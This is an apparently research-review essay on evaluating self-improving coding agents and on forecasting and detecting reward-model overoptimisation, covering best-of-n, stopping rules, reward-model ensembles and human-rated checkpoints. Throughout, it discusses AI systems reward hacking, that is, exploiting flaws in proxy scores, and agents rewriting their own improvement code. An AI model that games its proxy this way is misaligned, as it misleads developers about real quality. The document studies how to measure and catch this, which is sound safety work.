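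Some of that weakness could come from noise rather than a real difference between solving tasks and improving agents. Suppose true success rates vary between agents with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each agent attempts 60 tasks. Sampling noise would then have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so even if true ability predicted descendant performance perfectly, the measured score would correlate with it at only 0.61. Pooling results from a whole family reduces this noise, so the better correlations don't prove that family results contain information that a precise measurement of the agent itself would miss. Testing a few agents on several hundred tasks each before generating descendants from them would separate the two explanations.

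### What selecting on descendants gained

Wang, Piękos and colleagues gave all three methods the same first agent and up to 800 tests:

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours, SWE-bench | CPU-hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | did not finish | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
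| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is 34 tasks to 32, which could easily be due to chance, and the searches had reused these tasks to choose their agents. The reduction in computing time is much larger, but much of it may come from running tests and modifications in parallel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing parents by their descendants.

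A longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised success from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent scored 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. About two thirds of the gain carried over to new tasks. This is good evidence that the search found real improvements, though no rival method ran at the same scale.

Descendant performance is still a benchmark score, just one measured later. Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of programs in which every update raised a timed score and broke another task, and that chain would do very well by this measure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but let agents compare several test runs before each edit. Their agent rose from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing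 the Product, Not the Recursion*, note that it gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. An agent that Liu and colleagues evolved with the Huxley-Gödel method lost 3.4 points on one of those two.

### When solving and improving are different skills

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code. This assumption has little support outside programming, since getting better at writing poetry wouldn't make an agent better at editing its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both parts. Both belong to one editable program, so the search can improve either, and researchers can later separate them to see which part produced a gain.

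They first evolved these agents on two tasks. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the other was writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. They then moved the results to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To measure skill at improving agents, they held a meta agent fixed, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and recorded how much better the best one did than the starting agent on held-out test problems. They chose that best agent on separate validation problems. Each setting had five runs, and the table gives the median gain in grading accuracy:

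| What came from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 iterations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The original agent and the transferred ones all scored zero on mathematics grading at the start, so nobody could have predicted from those scores which would improve. The meta agents had acquired general tools for making improvements, such as a record of which changes had helped and a memory of earlier plans.

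These zeros exaggerate the contrast. The original task agent scored nothing because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The wide interval for the task agent alone also shows that results varied a lot between runs. The head start did not last when the meta agents could keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations. Runs from the transferred agents reached 0.64 and runs from the original agent reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

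Good scores on the earlier tasks did not guarantee later improvement either. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had customised by hand scored 0.59 on paper review and 0.35 on the robot task. The evolved hyperagents scored 0.71 and 0.37, but neither difference was statistically significant. Yet the customised agents produced no median improvement on mathematics grading. This may be partly because they worked within a fixed procedure that their designers had written for other tasks.

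### Starting two improvers from the same place

An improving agent changes its own starting point, which makes its progress hard to interpret. If the tenth round gains less than the first, the agent may have become worse at making improvements, or it may have already made the easy gains. If the tenth round gains more, the system may simply have reached a state that is easier to improve.

Let $g(s,I)$ be the expected gain when improver $I$ works on starting system $s$ with a fixed budget. A later improver $I'$ is better at $s$ if $g(s,I') > g(s,I)$. In a single run, we observe the early improver only on the early system and the later improver only on the later system. Chen and colleagues proved that if the state of the system determines which improver works on it, no number of such runs can rule out the possibility that the choice of improver makes no difference.

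Matching the starting systems' scores doesn't ensure a fair comparison between improvers. In one example, two systems both score zero, but any improver would raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early improver worked on the first system and a later improver on the second, the later one's gain would be 0.7 higher even though the two improvers were equally good.

A same-start comparison avoids this by giving both improvers the same material and budget, then testing what each produces. Such comparisons are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed that the improver itself had become better and 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran a same-start comparison with matched budgets. A coder who had not seen the team's classifications checked all these comparisons and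 agreed with the team on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, before the team settled the differences.

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a related comparison, between a version whose modifying agent can change and one whose modifying agent is fixed. The two versions soon work on different agents, so the comparison measures the value of letting the modifying agent change over a whole run. The proposed method came out ahead in 22 of the 23 studies that made any comparison.

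Same-start results are more mixed. The MetaRSI system ran its original and updated improvers on separate copies of the same released program. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2024 program that uses a language model to improve code, including its own, became a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The largest same-start result by far comes from the experiment with only the meta agents from *Hyperagents*, but the format problem makes its size hard to interpret.

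AIDE² is a system in which one AI research agent, working in an outer loop, repeatedly rewrites another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of new runs that started from the agent an earlier run had kept after 50 outer steps. That agent also did the rewriting in one set, while the original human-designed agent did it in the other. Each set had three runs of 50 steps, and the sets ended at 0.780 and 0.782.

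The researchers call this result inconclusive, and it doesn't show that the two agents improve others equally well. If scores from runs with the same improver had a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, three runs with each improver could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.045 or more. Both sets of runs might also have been near the same maximum score, in which case the number of steps each needed to get there would be more informative than the final scores.

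### Giving every model the same training first

In ordinary model training, the improver is a training method and the starting system is a model. Researchers can apply the same method to different models to find out which is the better base.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared language models from before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data for each task, probably because the newer models had already practised more on this kind of task. The original scores accurately measured how well each model did at the time, but they did not reliably predict which would do better after equal practice.

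Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). Without extra training, different benchmarks often ranked the models in conflicting orders. The rankings agreed much more when every model received the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before being tested on it. A base model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, also predicted its performance after fine-tuning. The score that forecast later gains here was therefore perplexity, not the score on the task itself.

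This should be more useful than a public ranking to a developer who plans to fine-tune a model. It is less informative about reinforcement learning or a much longer training run, because the models all received the same limited kind of fine-tuning.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

Researchers can also keep the starting policy fixed and change the reward model that trains it. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows training however accurately the reward model ranks answers. A small invented example shows how this can make a less accurate reward model the better teacher at first:

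| Answer | Probability at the start | True quality | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 49.5% | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| C | 49.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks every pair correctly, while the other wrongly ranks B above A. But the starting policy almost always writes B or C, and the accurate model gives those two nearly the same score. Under this policy, the variance of its scores is about 25 times smaller than the other model's.

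In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each answer has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines how likely the policy is to write it. Training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. At the start, true quality rises about 90 times faster with the less accurate reward model, because it quickly moves the policy from C to B. If training continues for long enough, that policy settles on B with a quality of 0.8, while the accurate reward model eventually leads to A with a quality of 1.

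Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. In the same example, best-of-4 gives an average quality of 0.760 with the accurate reward model and 0.753 with the other. So which reward model is better depends on the training method and how long training lasts.

Razin and colleagues supported their theory with training runs on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward more slowly than some less accurate ones. These runs are good evidence about the speed of improvement, but the theorem bounds only the time needed for a given gain. It doesn't show which reward model would eventually lead to the best policy.

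### Forecasting from a curve

One score can't separate a fast start from a high ceiling, but a series of scores from the same run sometimes can. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained language models on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. This is in-distribution feedback, and an automatic check of the final answer determined the score. With $C$ for the computing time so far, the curve is

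$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the score rises.

Suppose two training recipes start from the same model, which scores 0.20, and both have $B=1$. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

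| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 64,000 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, the fast recipe still has the higher score, but the slow one is improving more than twice as quickly. A developer who compared only the latest scores would keep the wrong recipe. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found real cases of this, in which larger batches and higher limits on answer length slowed early progress but raised the fitted ceiling. Many other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

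The researchers checked the forecasts by continuing the training runs. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and trained to about 45,000. In both cases the later scores stayed close to the forecast. Three repeated runs of one recipe gave ceilings that differed by about 0.02, so a smaller difference between two recipes is little evidence that one has a higher ceiling.

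This is strong evidence for forecasts out to two or three times the computing time already spent, but much weaker evidence for forecasts out to ten times. The score is also easier to predict late in a run because it changes slowly. In the example, the slow recipe gains only 0.04 between 16,000 and 32,000 GPU-hours. The formula can't predict a collapse because its curve can only rise towards a ceiling.

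The forecast also applies only to the kind of problem the researchers used to measure the curve. In some runs with small batches, scores on the held-out problems kept rising while results on other mathematics benchmarks stopped improving. A developer who cares about those other benchmarks would need a separate curve for them.

A score measures one system, regardless of how that system was produced. Fitting a curve to successive scores shows how a particular recipe changes a particular starting model, but the curve can forecast later scores only if the recipe stays the same. A self-improving agent changes its recipe whenever it rewrites the part of itself that makes modifications. Extrapolating from earlier rounds then assumes that the new improver will work about as well as the old one, and the only way to check this is to run both from the same starting point.

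## Can the gain be forecast before optimising, and a turning point caught in time?

Forecasting from successive scores requires running part of the optimisation first. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the gain before any optimisation takes place, using a few hundred outputs that several people have already rated. They call the method PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion). With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, its forecast is

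$$\text{gain} \approx A\,d + B\,d^2.$$

### What the two coefficients measure

Let $v$ be how far an output's average human rating lies above the mean rating, and let $Z$ be its proxy score, in standard deviations from the mean score. Then

$$A = \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}[vZ], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[vZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[vZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3].$$

PACE models optimisation as multiplying each output's probability by $e^{tZ}$ and rescaling, the reweighting that solves the KL-penalised objective. For small $t$, the average rating rises by about $t\,\mathbb{E}[vZ]$ and the KL divergence is about $t^2/2$. Since $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, $t$ is about $\sqrt2\,d$, and the rise is about $\sqrt2\,\mathbb{E}[vZ]\,d$, which is the term $A\,d$.

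$\mathbb{E}[vZ]$ is the correlation between proxy and rating, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings. Two proxies with the same correlation on the same outputs therefore have the same $A$. They can differ in $B$, which depends on where in the score range the good outputs are. The term with $\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$ corrects for skew in the score distribution, since a long upper tail makes KL grow faster.

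Suppose two proxies each score the same six answers, whose true qualities are 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 9:

| Proxy score | Quality of these answers under proxy P | Quality of these answers under proxy Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 |
| 1 | 5 and 9 | 5 and 5 |
| 2 | 7 and 7 | 7 and 9 |

Proxies P and Q both have a correlation of 0.64 with quality and $A=1.73$. P separates bad answers from the rest but doesn't distinguish good from very good, and it has $B=-0.5$. Q is informative mainly among the best answers and has $B=+0.5$. At 0.1 nats, PACE forecasts a gain of 0.50 for P and 0.60 for Q, and the exact gains are 0.49 and 0.59. Optimising as far as possible raises the average quality from 6 to 7 with P and to 8 with Q.

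For example, if $A=0.4$ and $B=-0.3$, then at 0.1 nats $d$ is 0.316 and the forecast is $0.126 - 0.030$, or about 0.10. Without $B$, it would be 0.13.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on ratings from three existing collections. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries, rated by five crowdworkers and three experts. The other two contain translations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and short stories from OpenMEVA. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the other raters' was the target. Another test used GPT-4o's score for each summary as the proxy.

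For each pairing of proxy and target, they estimated $A$ and $B$ on a random 30% of the items, forecast the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the average error at 0.1 nats, in each collection's own rating units:

| Proxy and collection | Actual gain | Error of PACE | Error with $A$ only | Error from variances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater, SummEval | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
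| GPT-4o, SummEval | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Human rater, WMT | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Human rater, OpenMEVA | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

PACE's forecasts were off by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. The last column shows a forecast based only on how much the ratings and the proxy scores vary, which assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality. For GPT-4o, that forecast was off by more than twice the actual gain, so a developer still needs to compare the proxy with the target.

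The formula matters less than the ratings. Isotonic regression, which fits any curve of rating against score that never falls, forecast about as well from the same data. $B$ is also hard to estimate precisely, and its 95% interval included zero in a quarter to a half of the splits. When Choi and colleagues raised 1% of the OpenMEVA proxy scores by eight standard deviations, the new estimates of $B$ were no longer positively correlated with the old ones. If a proxy has a few extreme scores, they therefore need cleaning before the forecast, or the forecast needs to use $A$ alone.

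The coefficients carry over only partly to new material. Choi and colleagues tried three transfers between datasets, and in each one the coefficients from the old dataset beat a forecast of no gain. From SummEval to WMT, the error was 0.044 on a standardised scale, and adding ratings from 30% of the WMT items reduced it to 0.026. Collecting such ratings takes fairly little work. A developer who already has one rating for each of 300 outputs needs 300 more judgements to add a second, and can use the same ratings for every proxy that scores those outputs.

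All of these tests reweighted a fixed pool of outputs without training a model. Choi and colleagues also ran a test with real training, using direct preference optimisation on a 3B Qwen model with 968 preference pairs labelled by a reward model. A different reward model, not used in training, stood in for human ratings. After the policy had moved about 0.04 nats, the target had risen by 0.021. PACE's forecast was about 0.038, and ideal reweighting over the same distance would have given 0.042.

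The forecast was close to the gain optimisation could achieve, but almost twice what training actually produced. Its average error was 0.017, only a little better than the 0.021 from forecasting no gain. Three training runs with one method aren't enough to tell whether halving the forecast is a usable rule.

### How short a range 0.1 nats is

Choi and colleagues mainly checked the forecast up to 0.1 nats. Best-of-2, the weakest form of best-of-n selection, is already at 0.19 nats. They examined 2,101 combinations of a proxy, a target and a value of $n$ from 2 to 64, and only four were within 0.1 nats. In those four, most items shared the top score, so selection could hardly change the distribution.

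The formula has a linear term and a squared one, like the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, but they fitted theirs over 10 nats of actual optimisation, while PACE extrapolates from the starting point. With $A=0.4$ and $B=-0.3$, the formula peaks at 0.44 nats, but this peak is not a predicted turning point. Choi and colleagues state that a negative $B$ means the gain is starting to flatten and does not predict a collapse.

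$B$ can be close to zero even when there is a turning point. In the earlier example with five possible outputs, where the proxy overrated two rare ones, $A=0.45$ and $B=0.005$, which gives practically a straight line. The forecast gain of 0.14 at 0.1 nats is correct, but the true reward still fell under stronger optimisation. The two overrated outputs were too rare at the start to bend the curve there.

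A developer can therefore use PACE to judge whether a proxy is worth optimising at all, and to estimate roughly how much the first small step will change the target. Judging the effect of further steps requires measuring the target during optimisation.

### Can the target turn more than once?

Stopping at the first fall makes sense if the target has only one peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a theorem to that effect. It covers methods with a single setting $\theta$ for how hard they optimise, such as the $n$ in best-of-n, and it has two main conditions:

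- Raising $\theta$ must increase the probability of high-scoring answers by a larger factor than that of lower-scoring ones.
- The rate at which the logarithm of an answer's probability changes with $\theta$ must increase with the answer's proxy score.

Best-of-n meets both conditions. If $u$ is the share of answers that score lower than the selected one, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the logarithm of that density changes with $n$ at the rate $1/n + \log u$. By the theorem, the average of any bounded true reward then has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

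As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose an answer's quality depends on its proxy rank as follows. The lower half is worthless (0), answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good (1), those between the 90th and 99th exploit a flaw in the proxy (0), and the top 1% really are excellent (1). The average quality under best-of-n is $0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.99^n$:

| $n$ | 1 | 3 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
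|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

Quality rises, falls and rises again, so there are two turning points. The proof uses a result about averaging one fixed function under a changing distribution, but the function here also changes with $\theta$. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if we also assume that average quality rises and then falls as proxy rank increases, with no second rise.

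That condition may often hold on average over many prompts, and the smooth curves Gao and colleagues measured are consistent with it. But it needn't hold for an individual prompt. On one of their prompts, a riddle about something full of holes, the gold reward fell and then rose again as $n$ grew.

Khalaf and colleagues built a method called HedgeTune on the theorem. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, replaces each proxy score by its rank $u$, and finds the $n$ at which the average true reward $r(u)$ stops rising:

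$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

For example, let $r(u) = u - u^{100}$. Quality then rises almost in step with proxy rank until the top 5%, where it falls to zero. Average quality under best-of-n is $\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}$, which peaks at 0.82 when $n=10$. At $n=100$ it is 0.49, the same as at $n=1$.

This uses labels efficiently, because one labelled set covers every value of $n$ and nobody has to run the optimisation. But estimates for large $n$ depend almost entirely on the few labelled answers near the top. By Choi and colleagues' formula, 1,000 labelled answers give an effective sample size of about 190 for best-of-10, and only about 20 for best-of-100. Detecting a flaw in the top 0.1% would depend on a single labelled answer.

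Khalaf and colleagues, by contrast, had plenty of target scores. In their main experiment, a gold reward model had scored 12,600 answers to each of the 800 prompts, about ten million in all. The best setting prevented the target score from falling there, as one would expect when the target is known for every answer.

They also tested a softer form of best-of-n, which picks among the $n$ answers at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the proxy score. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the best choice of $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around $n=50$ onward. Finding the best $\lambda$ also requires true scores.

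### Stopping before any possible fall

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that needs no measurements of the target during the run, only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. In their geometric picture, the proxy and the true reward are directions in a space of action frequencies. Suppose the angle between the two is at most $\theta$. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{rise in proxy score}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{length of the proxy's direction}.$$

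Distance here means the straight-line distance between the two sets of frequencies. A step at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy vector raises the score by $\cos\phi$ times the vector's length per unit of distance. The true reward's direction could be up to $\theta$ further from the step, so the true reward might fall once $\phi+\theta$ exceeds 90°, or equivalently once $\cos\phi < \sin\theta$.

The support agent with nine hours a day illustrates the rule. The true value was $x+2y$ and the proxy $2x+y$, for $x$ hours of answering and $y$ hours of checking. The angle between them is 37°, which gives a threshold of 1.34. While there are spare hours, the score rises by 2.24 per unit of distance. After that, the agent can only swap checking for answering, which raises the score by 0.71 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the agent stops there, at a value of 12, just before the value starts to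 drop.

With the better proxy, $x+1.5y$, the angle is only 7°. Swapping hours raises the score by 0.35 per unit, which is above the threshold of 0.22, so the agent correctly continues and reaches a value of 18. If the developer knows only that the angle is at most 15°, the threshold rises to 0.47. The agent then stops at 14.4 and loses a fifth of the achievable value.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Most of the original results had shown no fall.

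Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall is essential, and that seems right. But it is hard to use on a language model. The developer would have to estimate how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and with so many situations this takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. The developer would also have to estimate the angle, for example from expert judgements of the true reward, and the guarantee is lost if that estimate is too low.

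### Disagreement between reward models

Another possible warning is disagreement among several reward models about an answer. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with ensembles of reward models that differed only in their random starting points. They optimised cautious combinations of the models' scores, such as the lowest score. With best-of-n, this practically eliminated the fall in gold reward and improved the final result by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the rest.

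Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues soon found that ensembles helped more when the models had also been pretrained separately. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their models tended to make similar mistakes.

Suppose five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70, 0.68, 0.72, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Has a flaw that one model misses | 0.95, 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
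| Has a flaw that all the models miss | 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The ensemble rejects the answer that a single model would have wrongly picked, but it still picks the last answer. Its members' scores are as close together for that answer as for the sound one, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal this mistake.

Wolf and colleagues found no clear advantage in averaging reward models over using only the newest one. Wang and colleagues used the average of two models as their gold standard, and it missed a collapse in factual answers. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that the target is still rising, though strong disagreement is a good reason to collect labels.

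### Measuring the target during the run

The remaining option is to score the target itself at intervals. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler that does this for companies running many customers' training jobs. It stops a job when scores on a downstream evaluation show that the reward model is being overoptimised. In simulation, 98% of the jobs it flagged were overoptimising the reward model, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Rules that stopped every job at a fixed point, or when its training loss levelled off, either flagged far too many healthy jobs or caught only half as many bad ones. Nobody has yet confirmed these figures on real training runs.

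*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested early stopping on Llama 2 7B, using an automatic detector of reward hacking to choose when to stop. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to those from full training, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 was the only judge in that comparison, so the result is weak evidence of what people would have preferred.

A developer with access to human raters could proceed like this:

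1. Before the run, set aside a sample of prompts and use them for nothing else.
2. At equal intervals, have the current policy answer all of them. Mix in some answers from the starting policy, to check that the raters' standards haven't shifted, and have people rate everything without knowing which policy wrote it.
3. From the third checkpoint on, take the latest change in the average rating and subtract the change before it. This estimates how much the slope has changed.
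4. Stop the run if the result is below a threshold chosen in advance and the latest change is itself negative. A smaller slope alone may just be ordinary flattening.

The sample has to be larger than one might expect. If $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ are the average ratings at three successive checkpoints, the change in slope is $Y_3 - 2Y_2 + Y_1$. Each prompt's own difficulty cancels out. What remains is the noise in each rating, with standard deviation $\tau$. With $m$ prompts, the variance of the estimate is $(1+4+1)\,\tau^2/m$. To detect a change of $\Delta$ with 80% probability, the developer needs

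$$m = \frac{6\,\tau^2\,(z+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $z$ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms and is 1.64 for a rate of 5%.

Suppose ratings are out of ten, $\tau$ is 1, and the target has been rising by 0.1 points per interval. If it starts to fall by 0.1 points per interval, $\Delta=0.2$ and the developer needs about 930 prompts. If it only stops rising, $\Delta=0.1$ and the developer needs about 3,700.

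Those numbers are for a single look. With ten looks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of stopping a healthy run would be around 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of looks:

| Looks | False-alarm rate per look | Prompts to detect a fall ($\Delta=0.2$) | Prompts to detect a halt ($\Delta=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 930 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1,750 | 7,000 |
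| 100 | 0.05% | 2,560 | 10,200 |

Taking ten looks nearly doubles the sample, and taking a hundred nearly triples it. People must also rate every prompt again at every checkpoint, which adds more ratings than the larger sample does. Ten looks require twelve checkpoints, so detecting the fall would take about 21,000 ratings.

Checking less often is well worth the delay in noticing a turn, because it requires far fewer ratings. With intervals twice as long, the same turn changes the slope by 0.4 per interval, and the run has six checkpoints and four looks. About 360 prompts are then enough, for 2,100 ratings in total, a tenth as many as before. The developer notices the turn after the target has fallen by 0.2 points instead of 0.1.

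These figures assume that the turn falls on a checkpoint. If it falls halfway between two, only half of the change appears at each of two looks. The developer can guard against missing it by also comparing each average with the one from two checkpoints earlier, a difference with a variance of only $2\tau^2/m$. At the original spacing, with ten looks, about 580 prompts would be enough to detect a fall of 0.2 points, wherever the turn was.

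Reusing the sample in this way is safe as long as the ratings decide only whether the run stops. The checkpoint policies are then the same whatever the ratings are, so the list of policies is fixed in advance and reuse adds little error. If the developer reacts to a poor rating by changing the reward model or the learning rate, later policies depend on those particular prompts, and the developer needs new prompts for the next run.
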